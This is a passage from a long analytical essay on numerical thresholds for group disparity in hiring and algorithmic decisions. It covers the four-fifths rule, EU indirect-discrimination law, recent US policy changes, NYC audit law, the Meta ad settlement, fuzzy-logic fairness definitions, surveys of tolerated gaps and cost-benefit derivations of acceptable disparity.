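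This objection is serious if the rule is used to certify that a firm doesn't discriminate, but less serious if it is used to choose which cases to investigate. People can learn from any published line how much disparity they can get away with. The 1978 exceptions limit the damage by letting an agency pursue a firm above the line, but only if someone at the agency looks beyond the ratio.

### Judging each case on its facts

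European Union law sets no numerical cutoff for indirect discrimination. Its directives define indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that puts a protected group at "a particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed how the EU's Court of Justice applies this definition and found no consistent threshold. For instance, the court has asked whether a rule affects "considerably" more women than men without specifying how many more.

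Wachter and colleagues regard much of this flexibility as deliberate. Judges decide whom to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large it must be based on the facts of each dispute. A developer who builds a fixed cutoff into software takes those decisions away from the courts. A judge can also consider what a ratio leaves out, such as whether people lost a job or a discount, and how long the disparity has lasted.

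The *Seymour-Smith* case is an example of this approach. In the UK, employees once needed two years' service before the law protected them from unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The difference is 8.5 percentage points, close to the 8 points in the hiring example, and the impact ratio is 0.89. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable disparity, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The case then returned to the UK's highest court, where a majority of the judges decided that the gap, which had lasted until 1991, was large enough to need a justification. They found that the government had given one.

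The four-fifths rule would have let that gap pass unless an exception applied. The European approach took into account that the gap had lasted for years, which was relevant. But the claimants lost their jobs in 1991 and didn't get a final answer until 2000, and two senior courts took different views of the evidence along the way. An employer who wants to know whether a gap of 8 points is acceptable learns very little from the case. Few people affected by a screening program will ever bring a case, partly because rejected applicants rarely know how the program treated everyone else.

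Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a standard statistic that developers would report and courts would interpret. It compares a group's share of rejections with its share of selections. In the hiring example, group B makes up 54% of the rejections and 46% of the shortlist. The conditional version makes the same comparison among similar applicants, such as those who applied for the same kind of job. Courts would get consistent evidence and still decide how large a gap is acceptable.

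The two approaches are more similar than they look, because American courts also judge the facts of each case once it gets past the first step, and the Guidelines allow for context even at that step. They differ on whether a number should influence which cases get attention. The argument for a number is strong when there are too many cases to examine individually, because an agency without a published number will still have to ignore most cases and will do so by some unpublished standard.

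### The rule's standing in late 2026

The US government is abandoning the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable for unequal results alone, whatever the employers probably intended. It interprets Title VII as using disparate impact only to detect practices that carry a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this interpretation, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and employers can be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job.

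Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. It kept its requirements that selection methods be job-related and professionally developed, and it is taking comments before deciding whether to make the change final. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and will probably change little in practice for private employers.

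The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines in two parts. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that, as of July, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 on the interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule, to take effect in January 2027. Rescinding the record-keeping requirements would need a separate proposal and public comment. By 20 October, the EEOC had sent its rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December, so the 1978 text seems to remain formally in force.

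Official signals have been mixed. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that on 24 June a White House office renewed its approval for data collection under the Guidelines until June 2029. This may be the same approval that the National Law Review later said the government had posted in June and corrected within days.

Rescission would not repeal disparate impact law, because Congress put it in the statute. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that the opinion does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. But the four-fifths rule was meant to help federal agencies decide which cases to pursue, and it is of little use for that if they have stopped pursuing them. People who keep using 0.8 will increasingly do so out of habit, or because a state or a court still finds it helpful.

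### Objections to the liability and objections to the number

The opinion never mentions the four-fifths rule or the figure 0.8. Its main objection is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, and its leading example is New Haven's decision to discard the exam. Neither moving the line to 0.7 or 0.9 nor perfectly justifying 0.8 would meet that objection, because an employer would still have to watch its results by race and might still adjust them.

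Critics of the opinion also argue about liability, not the 0.8 cutoff. A group of former EEOC leaders, whose statement Husch Blackwell summarises, say that the opinion ignores the text of Title VII and decades of precedent. They call disparate impact protection "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. One of them, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law sets the right test for any screening method, old or new, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Someone could accept that argument and still think 0.8 is a poor cutoff.

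The Office of Legal Counsel complains that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact" on some group, so that employers have to consider race in nearly everything they do. This is partly an argument for a tolerance. If any difference counted, almost every employer would have to justify its methods, whereas a line at 0.8 spares those with small gaps. But employers would still have to measure the gap, and a sharp line can increase the temptation to select people by group. A firm that has shortlisted 399 people from group B knows that one more will bring the ratio to 0.80, and it may choose that person because of his or her group.

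Objections to the four-fifths number are separate from objections to the liability itself. Nobody has published a reason for the number, it is unreliable in small samples, and a ratio of selection rates can hide a large ratio of rejection rates. Better evidence or a better measure could answer these objections without changing what employers are liable for. A government that opposes the liability therefore has no need to look for a better number, and people who support the liability can accept a different one.

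### Publishing the ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year. They must publish each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help a plaintiff who sues under other laws.

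In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Employers with low ratios also have an incentive to decide that their tools aren't covered, so the published ratios are probably better than typical.

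Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The measure can miss differences among the highest scorers. For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 from each score above the median, but the top 200 include 160 from group A and 40 from group B. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

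New York's experience is a poor test of whether a pass mark would help, because so few employers published anything. It does suggest that requiring employers to publish their numbers has little effect when they can decide whether the requirement applies to them and the authorities rarely check. A pass mark would give readers a verdict they could understand, but it would also give employers with low ratios another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them.

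### Targets that one company agreed to meet

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further by setting numerical targets. The department had alleged that Meta's software for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex, among other characteristics. Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the audience that saw an advertisement closer to the audience the advertiser had made eligible. The settlement calls the gap between the two audiences the variance. It is roughly the share of the advertisement's views that would have to go to a different group for the audiences to match.

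The parties announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and the variance by estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less for 81.0%. An outside reviewer would check the results, and a court would supervise the agreement until June 2026.

Targets like these have advantages. They apply to a known system, both parties agreed to them, and someone other than Meta checks them. But the agreement contains two cutoffs, one for the variance of each advertisement and another for the share of advertisements that must meet it. The decimals in 91.7% and 81.0% presumably reflect what the parties thought the system could achieve, since they don't follow from any theory of fairness. The second cutoff also leaves 8.3% of advertisements with no limit on variance by sex, and 19% with no limit on variance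 by race.

A variance of 10% can be large too. If half the eligible audience are women and they receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%, but women see the advertisement at only two-thirds the rate of men. That ratio is below four-fifths, so it would fail the four-fifths rule. If a minority makes up a tenth of the eligible audience and none of its members see the advertisement, the variance is also 10%, so the advertisement meets the target.

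In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. They found that it reduced the variance, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement counts views rather than the number of different people who see an advertisement, and it allows Meta to narrow a gap by showing housing advertisements to fewer people in every group. Imana and colleagues also tried another method, which met the settlement's aims and reached more people in all groups at a lower cost.

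## The case for deriving cutoffs from people's judgements through fuzzy logic

The targets in the Meta settlement came from a negotiation between a company and a government department. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want the people a system affects to have a say in such numbers. They propose that logicians write a single definition of fairness in fuzzy logic, and that people in each setting supply the numbers that go into it. The definition then turns those numbers into a verdict. If this works, the cutoff comes from people's judgements in that setting rather than from an auditor's guess or another field.

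### Truth values and three logics

Fuzzy logic gives a statement a truth value from 0 (entirely false) to 1 (entirely true), whereas ordinary logic allows only true or false. A truth value can be a probability, but it can also express an opinion, such as how much someone agrees that a hiring process discriminates.

To calculate with truth values, we need a rule for conjunction ("X and Y") and a rule for implication ("if X, then Y"). Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use three logics that share a set of axioms, called Basic fuzzy Logic, but differ in these two rules. In all three, an implication has a truth value of 1 if Y is at least as true as X. The table gives the implication's truth value when X is truer than Y, where x and y are the truth values of X and Y.

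| Logic | "X and Y" | "If X, then Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max{x + y − 1, 0} | 1 − x + y |
| Product | x · y | y / x |
| Gödel | the smaller of x and y | y |

(The paper's own table has "min" instead of "max" in the Łukasiewicz conjunction. That is a misprint, since it would make every conjunction zero or less.)

If two statements have truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, their conjunction has a truth value of 0.7 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.72 in Product logic and 0.8 in Gödel logic.

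### The logic determines the measure

In this framework, discrimination is the extent to which two groups can be told apart by some base measure. Take the statements "applicants from A get shortlisted", with a truth value of 0.50, and "applicants from B get shortlisted", with a truth value of 0.42. The groups are indistinguishable if each statement implies the other. The implication from B to A is entirely true because 0.50 is more than 0.42. The implication from A to B has a truth value of 1 − 0.50 + 0.42 = 0.92 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84 in Product logic and 0.42 in Gödel logic. Joining the two implications with "and" leaves those values unchanged. Discrimination is one minus the result, so it is 0.08, 0.16 or 0.58 respectively.

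The first two numbers are familiar, since 0.08 is the rate difference and 0.16 is one minus the impact ratio. Auditors usually choose between a difference and a ratio out of habit, but here the choice follows from a rule for reasoning with uncertain statements, which makes it much clearer.

The Gödel measure is less attractive. It is one minus the lower rate, so it depends mostly on how low that rate is. It also jumps as soon as the rates differ. If the system shortlisted 500 people from each group, both implications would be entirely true and discrimination would be 0, but with 499 from group B it would be 0.501. The formula in the paper omits the exception for equal rates, so it would give 0.50 even when the rates are equal. The measure makes more sense for accuracy, where a low value for any group is bad in itself.

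Fuzzy logic also helps with the problem that closeness is not transitive, as the example of group C (46% shortlisted) showed. In Łukasiewicz logic, "A and C have equal rates" and "C and B have equal rates" each have a truth value of 0.96. Their conjunction has a value of 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, the same as "A and B have equal rates". In Product logic, the two values are 0.92 and 0.913, and their conjunction is their product, 0.84. So when a person reasons from A to C to B, the truth value falls at each step, and the conclusion is never stronger than the rates support. An auditor who records only "close" or "not close" loses this information. This seems to me the best argument for the framework, though it supports reporting truth values and does not yet supply a cutoff.

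### A cutoff from Łukasiewicz logic

The cutoff comes from three further definitions. Let e be the truth value of discrimination and s the truth value of group membership, which the paper also describes as encountering a member of the group.

1. Imbalance is an implication from group membership to some property. When there are members of the group, imbalance must imply discrimination, so it can't be truer than e. When there are none, it counts as entirely true.
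2. Bias is the conjunction of group membership and imbalance. Its truth value can therefore be no higher than that of "group membership and discrimination", which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call worst-case bias.
3. Fairness is the negation of bias, in the strict sense that "bias" and "fairness" cannot both hold. Formally, it is the implication "if there is bias, then something entirely false is true".

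In Łukasiewicz logic, worst-case bias is

max{e + s − 1, 0},

which is zero whenever e ≤ 1 − s. The tolerance is therefore 1 − s, the truth value of *not* encountering a member of the group. For the hiring system e is 0.08. If s is 0.92, worst-case bias is 0.08 + 0.92 − 1 = 0, and the system is entirely fair. If s is 0.95, the tolerance is only 0.05 and bias is 0.03.

The common tolerances of 0.10 and 0.05 thus correspond to s values of 0.90 and 0.95. This gives the tolerances a logical interpretation, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos found missing from current practice.

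But fairness in this logic is a matter of degree. When bias is 0.03, fairness is 0.97, and the framework does not determine whether that is good enough, so somebody has to decide. If s is 0.95, an auditor who requires fairness of 1 allows a rate difference of up to 1 − s, or 0.05. An auditor who accepts fairness of 0.95 or higher allows a difference of up to 0.10, twice as much.

### Why a ratio rule needs another premise

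In Product logic, worst-case bias is s · e, which is zero only if s or e is zero. For the hiring system, where s is 0.95 and e is 0.16, it is about 0.15. Fairness is then 0 rather than 0.85, because strict negation in Product logic turns any value above zero into 0. A system that shortlisted 500 people from group A and 499 from group B would also have a fairness of 0. Gödel logic also gives both systems a fairness of 0.

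Product logic can model probability theory, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos regard this as a general version of the objection to thresholds on probabilities. To allow a cutoff, they add to the definition of bias a condition that ignores discrimination below some tolerance. To match the four-fifths rule, the tolerance would have to be 0.2. The hiring system's discrimination of 0.16 is below that, so its bias would fall to 0 and its fairness would rise to 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, fairness would stay at 0.

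The extra condition depends on the premise that whatever the tolerance represents implies discrimination with at least some truth. Their example is numerical imprecision: computers round their calculations, so it would be silly to condemn a system over an impact ratio of 0.999999. They add that the strategy fails if people can think of cases in which the premise is entirely false. Even if the premise holds, rounding cannot justify 100 missing places out of 500. The 0.2 tolerance in the four-fifths rule would have to represent something else, and the logic does not specify what.

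People's beliefs about the group also stop mattering here, because once the tolerance is in the definition, any value of s above zero leads to the same verdict. An auditor who prefers ratios would have to ask people for the tolerance directly, and would then have little need for fuzzy logic.

### What a respondent would be asked to judge

In Łukasiewicz logic the tolerance depends on s, so it matters what s means to the person who supplies it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that the meaning of "encountering" a group member will differ between contexts, and the several meanings they mention lead to very different tolerances.

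One reading of s is the statistical chance of meeting somebody from the group. Half the applicants in the hiring example come from group B, so s and the tolerance would both be 0.5. The system could then shortlist 50% of group A and nobody from group B, and still count as entirely fair. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the tolerance would be 0.95. This reading gives the least protection to the smallest groups, which can hardly be the intention.

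Alternatively, s could describe the applicants the auditor is examining. They certainly belong to group B, so s would be 1 and the tolerance 0, which would again require exact equality.

The most promising suggestion is that s could express how far society sets the group apart. A strongly separated group would then have an s close to 1 and a tolerance close to 0, while a group that hardly anyone notices, such as people born in March, would have a large tolerance. That ordering is sensible, but the scale is a problem. Moving s from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the minimum number of places for group B from 400 to 450, and I doubt that anyone can tell whether a group is separate to degree 0.90 or 0.95. Respondents who don't know that the tolerance will be 1 − s are setting a cutoff without realising it, and those who do know can work backwards from the tolerance they want, so it would be simpler to ask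 them for the tolerance directly.

### Choosing the logic

Somebody must also choose the logic, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos put that choice in plain terms by asking what happens to a claim as more and more uncertain statements are added to it. They recommend Łukasiewicz logic if the claim eventually becomes entirely false, Gödel logic if it is never weaker than its weakest part, and Product logic if some truth always remains.

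The heap argument shows how these options differ. Suppose the statement "removing one more person from group B's shortlist leaves the system as fair as before" has a truth value of 0.998. Joining 500 such statements with "and" gives a truth value of 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, about 0.37 in Product logic and 0.998 in Gödel logic. After 500 removals nobody from group B is on the shortlist, so Łukasiewicz logic gives the most believable answer. An auditor could defend choosing it for that reason, without a questionnaire.

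A respondent who answers the abstract question can't be expected to foresee the effect of their answer. With s at 0.95, the hiring system's fairness is either 0.97 or 0, depending on that answer. It is also easy to translate answers into the wrong logic. In the paper's worked example, the imagined participants care most about preserving a kernel of truth, which by the list above means Product logic, but the example then uses Gödel logic.

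People who train AI systems with fuzzy logic choose it for other reasons. In *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks* (2023), Greco, Alberici and colleagues wrote demographic parity as a logical statement that "everyone in the privileged group gets a positive prediction" is exactly as true as "everyone in the unprivileged group gets a positive prediction". They then trained a classifier to fit its data and make this statement as true as possible. They chose Gödel's rule for implication and the product rule for conjunction because that mixture trained best, without considering anyone's beliefs about fairness.

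The method worked well on census data about income. The positive rates of men and women differed by 0.200 in the data and by 0.012 for the trained system. Accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 80.5% for a system trained without the parity statement. But the amount of parity depended on the weight that Greco and colleagues gave the statement, and the rates came close to equality only at a weight of about 2.7. The logic does not determine this weight, and whoever sets it is in effect setting a tolerance.

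### An invented questionnaire

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave the rigorous collection of judgements to future work, but an appendix illustrates a possible procedure with made-up answers. Participants look at five sets of hiring results and rate the discrimination in each from 0 to 100%. Researchers choose measures that seem to track the ratings, which in this example are the rate difference and one minus the impact ratio. They then train a small neural network to predict the ratings from these measures, and the participants check whether its errors matter.

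Deriving cutoffs from people's judgements lets them express views that no standard measure captures, for instance that a large ratio gap is less serious when the rate difference is small. However, a neural network can fit almost any five numbers, and the example tests it on the same five cases it was fitted to, so its rating of a sixth case could differ greatly from the participants' own.

The appendix then evaluates a new system with an impact ratio of 0.77. The network's output for discrimination is 0.19. The group makes up 5% of the population, so s is 0.05. The definition also includes a business necessity exception, for cases where an employer has a good reason to treat the group differently. The resulting fairness is 1.

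Krasanakis and Papadopoulos point out that the system comes out as fair for any positive value of business necessity, and they warn that people should examine such definitions critically. The problem is wider than they describe, because the formula also gives a fairness of 1 when business necessity is zero, so every possible system passes. The participants' answers therefore had no effect on the verdict, and no participant could have known this while filling in the questionnaire.

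This is only a toy example, and a logician could repair it. But it matters for the plan to have logic experts write the formulas, social scientists collect the judgements and computer scientists run the result, because the people whose judgements are supposed to justify the verdict are the least able to check the formula.

### How much disparity people say they accept

A simpler approach is to ask people directly how large a difference between groups they would accept. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) did this in *EARN Fairness* with 18 people who had no background in AI. Each person first spent an hour with a program that explained different fairness measures for a credit-rating system.

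The answers ranged from 0 to 30%, with a mean of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 7.5. Five people chose 5% and another five chose 10%. If we apply the answers to the hiring system's gap of 8 percentage points, nine people would accept it, eight would reject it, and one set the limit at exactly 8%. (They were thinking about credit, and might have answered differently about jobs.)

Luo and colleagues describe the average as stricter than the law and most current practice. It is only slightly stricter than current practice, since half the participants would allow the 10% that practitioners often use. The comparison with the law is also doubtful, because the four-fifths rule applies to a ratio, so when rates are low it allows a smaller difference than most participants would accept.

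Most respondents left some room for unfairness because they thought perfection was impossible. One said that "absolute perfection in fairness and accuracy is unattainable". This is a guess about what engineers can achieve, not a judgement that a gap of 5% or 10% is acceptable. If an engineer showed that a gap of 1% was easy to reach, they would no longer have this reason to tolerate a larger one.

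Seven of the 18 also allowed larger gaps for groups defined by several characteristics than for groups defined by one, and only one person allowed smaller gaps. One participant explained that more factors called for more leeway. People who worry about intersectional discrimination would generally conclude the opposite.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked for more detail in a later study, *I think this is fair*. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise and analysed the answers of the 26 who judged fairness by the system's results. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose which characteristics mattered in credit rating, picked a fairness measure for each, and answered the question "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" with a number from 0 to 100%. The table shows the averages for four of the most popular combinations.

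| Characteristic | What should be equal | People who chose it | Average tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker | True and false positive rates | 5 | 3.2% |
| Number of dependents | Positive rates among otherwise comparable people | 3 | 3.5% |
| Having a telephone | The result if only this fact changed | 6 | 4.75% |
| Age | The result if only this fact changed | 5 | 6.0% |

These tolerances are much stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts often use, but each average comes from three to six people. When participants invented their own measures, usually by combining existing ones, their tolerances ran from 0.5% to 40%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that percentages on different measures may not be comparable. For example, a 5% difference in error rates is not equivalent to a 5% chance that a person's result would change.

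Nobody in this study chose demographic parity, so it provides no tolerance for the shortlisting gap in the hiring example. That may be the more important finding, and a ranking exercise in *Negotiating AI fairness* supports it. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) had 48 stakeholders rank four base measures by how important it was to make them equal between groups. For financial decisions, they ranked true positive rates first, and equal positive rates mattered less to them than the alternatives. The hiring system has equal true positive rates, so people with these priorities would have nothing to object to, whatever their tolerance. An auditor who asks how large a gap is acceptable before asking which measure should be equal could collect precise answers about a measure that respondents don't care about.

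Strict tolerances are also hard to check. With a tolerance of 3.2 points and true positive rates near 50%, an equivalence test would need at least about 1,300 qualified people in each group. The participants in the later study explored the results of only 200 loan applications.

Asking people for a percentage may be part of the difficulty, since few have practice expressing unfairness that way. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) describes a survey that shows people concrete results instead. In one question, a hospital can choose among three systems for detecting cancer. The first is right 88% of the time for patients of two races, the second is right 83% of the time for both, and the third is right 88% of the time for one race and 78% for the other. Respondents comparing the second and third systems must choose between equal accuracy and a 10-point gap with the same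 average. The survey varies the accuracy figures and how much training data each group has. An auditor could extend this design by shrinking the gap until respondents stop preferring the equal system, which would reveal how large a gap they tolerate without asking them to name a figure. It would also show respondents what they would give up for equality, which they have to imagine when asked for a percentage.

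### Combining answers that conflict

Each of these methods produces many answers, but an audit needs one cutoff. Luo and colleagues suggest taking the most common answer, letting people negotiate, or using optimisation to satisfy everyone as far as possible. The 18 tolerances from the earlier credit study show how much the result depends on this choice. The last column assumes that the employer shortlists 500 people from group A and that a difference equal to the tolerance passes.

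| Method | Tolerance | Hiring system | Fewest from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 0 | Fails | 500 |
| Most common answer (a tie) | 0.05 or 0.10 | Fails or passes | 450 or 400 |
| Median | 0.09 | Passes | 410 |
| Mean | 0.093 | Passes | 408 |
| Most lenient answer | 0.30 | Passes | 200 |

The most common answer doesn't establish whether the hiring system's 8% gap exceeds the cutoff, though it sounds like the democratic choice. The mean gives an answer, but with little certainty. Even if the 18 people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the population's mean would run from about 5.5% to 13%, which includes the 8% gap.

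Fuzzy logic doesn't remove the problem. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos provide rules for combining several groups or several kinds of bias. They also mention a literature on merging beliefs within the same family of logics, but they say that nobody has applied it to beliefs about definitions of fairness. The result also depends on the order of the steps. The hiring system is entirely fair if we convert each of the 18 tolerances into a value of s, average those values and then apply the Łukasiewicz formula, but its fairness is 0.98 if we apply the formula for each person and then average the verdicts.

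Negotiation lets people change their minds for reasons, which is an advantage. Luo and colleagues put their participants into teams to agree on a fairness measure. One team of six voted to narrow the options, split evenly between the last two, and after a long discussion agreed to use one measure first and the other when somebody complained. In another team, every member explained their preferences, but nobody changed their mind. Voting also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, so the team turned to a compromise that combined two measures. These teams were negotiating about measures, not tolerances. People might agree on a number more easily because they can split the difference, but being halfway between 5% and 10% doesn't justify 7.5% as a tolerance.

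The result also depends on who takes part. In the later credit study, 29 of the 30 people recruited had a university degree and 19 were in their twenties. Gibin and colleagues deliberately recruited people at risk of discrimination, such as migrants and women at risk of social exclusion. They don't claim that their survey of 171 people is representative, and they say future work should use a more representative sample if it aims to extract numerical criteria. One participant in their workshops explained why he was comfortable with decisions by AI: "I feel OK, because I am an educated white young male".

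Luo and colleagues tried to limit this effect by not telling participants whether the system would rate their own credit as good or bad, since people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them. That helps with individual results, but people still know which groups they belong to. Luo and colleagues also warn that the most common answer may not protect anyone if the bias is widespread in society. In a town where most people think group B deserves fewer jobs, an accurate survey would produce a high tolerance for the gap in jobs, but that tolerance would be a poor reason to accept the gap.

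Suppose members of group A would accept a difference of 0.10 and members of group B only 0.05. If both groups' answers have equal weight, the average is 0.075 and the hiring system fails. If four-fifths of respondents come from group A, the average is 0.09 and it passes. Deciding how much each group's answers should count is itself a question of fairness between groups.

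## The case for deriving cutoffs from consequences

People surveyed about acceptable disparity are usually asked for a number without being told what closing the gap would require. Another approach is to weigh the consequences and count a disparity as too large if reducing it would do more good than harm. The hiring system's gap of 0.08 might then be acceptable at one employer and unacceptable at another, depending on how the lost interviews affect people in group B and how hard it is to build a fairer system.

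Deriving a cutoff from consequences is a form of consequentialism, which *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes roughly as the view that outcomes are all that matter. The approach is attractive here because it gives a reason for choosing a particular number. If an auditor takes 0.05 from another field, that number has no connection to the employer's circumstances, but a tolerance based on harms and costs will change when they do.

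### A threshold for people, with no cutoff for groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a threshold from costs and benefits, although it is a threshold for selecting people. Suppose a court must decide whom to detain before trial. Detaining a defendant has a cost c, and preventing a crime has a benefit b. If the defendant would commit a crime with probability r, detention is worthwhile when r · b is at least c, or

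r ≥ c / b.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the burden of detention, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50%. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medicine in the 2023 version of the paper. If the benefit of early treatment for diabetes is 50 times the burden of the test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2%.

An employer could do the same by interviewing everyone whose chance of being qualified is high enough to justify the interview. If that includes 50% of group A and 42% of group B, the gap is a by-product of a calculation that sets no cutoff for it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that forcing rates to be equal can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In their example of college admissions, several popular definitions of fairness typically produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared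 than the college could get by pursuing those two goals directly. They say the spirit of their criticism also applies to rules that allow a gap of up to ε. If they are right, the constraint should be removed rather than loosened with a tolerance.

But the simple calculation counts only the effects of each decision taken separately. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that it may fail when places are limited or when one person's result affects other people. Both are common in hiring. A persistent gap might discourage people in group B from applying, or leave them with few colleagues who can recommend them for the next job. The calculation should include any harm the gap causes.

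### Putting a price on a gap

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, show how to include it. Their example is a programme that gives people free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail, and some people miss theirs because they have no way to get there. A public defender's office could spend its limited budget to prevent as many missed dates as possible, but this favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper.

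In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than white clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated the programme with the office's records, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got one would attend. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. The ratio is 0.73, so the programme would fail a four-fifths rule for spending, which doesn't take into account how many people would go to jail if the office spent the money differently.

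Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead give each possible policy a score,

score = value of the results − Σ λ × |group's average spending − overall average spending|,

where Σ adds up the penalties for all the groups and λ says how much a difference in spending matters, compared with getting people to court. The best policy is the one with the highest score that the office can afford. It may leave some gap, and the size of that gap comes out of the calculation.

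### The best gap for the hiring system

A simpler version works for the hiring system. Suppose the employer can raise group B's shortlisting rate while leaving group A's at 50%. Let g₀ be the current gap between the two rates and g the gap that remains afterwards. Assume that the harm from the remaining gap is a · g², so doubling the gap quadruples the harm, and that the loss from closing the rest is b · (g₀ − g)².

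The squared cost is plausible if the employer has already set its bar where an interview is only just worthwhile. The first people below the bar are almost as promising as those above it, so interviewing them costs little, but each further person is a worse prospect. If prospects decline steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the number added. (In some settings US law forbids adjusting decisions to equalise groups, so the employer might have to find a better test instead, with different costs.)

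The total to minimise is

a · g² + b · (g₀ − g)².

It is lowest where closing a little more of the gap would cost exactly as much as the harm it would prevent. That happens when a · g = b · (g₀ − g), which gives

g = b · g₀ / (a + b).

| Weights | Best remaining gap, starting from 0.08 | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| a = b/3 | 0.06 | 440 |
| a = b | 0.04 | 460 |
| a = 3b | 0.02 | 480 |

The result follows from the stakes, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute a, b or the shape of the two curves. Arguing about those is more useful than arguing about whether 0.05 sounds small. The employer can estimate b from its own records of how people with different scores perform. No one can estimate a from data, because it expresses how bad it is for group B to have fewer interviews.

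Taken literally, however, the formula implies that every gap should be reduced. It reduces a gap of 0.08 to 0.04 and a gap of 0.01 to 0.005, so it gives an auditor a target but no cutoff below which a gap is small enough to leave alone. A cutoff requires a fixed cost, such as the price of replacing the software. When a = b, moving to the best gap halves the total, which saves a · g₀²/2. If replacing the software costs 0.00125a, the change is worthwhile only when g₀ is above 0.05. This cutoff depends on the price of replacing the software as well as on fairness.

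The best gap also depends on where the employer starts. With equal weights, an employer with a gap of 0.20 should stop at 0.10, which is larger than the gap the first employer started with. This makes sense as advice, since the second employer starts with a larger gap, but it is an odd standard of fairness for an applicant from group B, who would be better off at the first employer even if it changed nothing.

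The best gap also depends on how harm grows with the gap. If each lost interview does the same harm h, however many there are, the harm is h · g instead of a · g², and the best gap falls to zero once h reaches 0.16b. With the squared version, it never reaches zero. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a penalty without a square because it makes the best policy much easier to compute. That is a fair reason in practice, but it means that a choice made for computational convenience can determine whether full equality is ever the best answer.

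### Who sets the weights

Choosing a point on a curve of available trade-offs still requires weights. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) plots such a curve for the COMPAS data. The most accurate model has a false positive rate of about 0.37 for the worst-treated group. Reducing that rate to zero raises the overall error to 0.44, not much better than tossing a coin. The paper then supposes that a rate of 0.05 is acceptable. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues more generally that such a curve identifies the options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, but that there is no technical way to choose among them.

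Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose showing policymakers pairs of concrete outcomes and finding the λ that best fits their choices. They also asked 136 Americans how to divide rides between Black and white residents when the Black residents lived farther away. Most would give up some court appearances to provide more rides to Black clients, but they disagreed widely about how many. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) lists two practical obstacles to the consequentialist approach: learning such preferences and estimating the effects of decisions.

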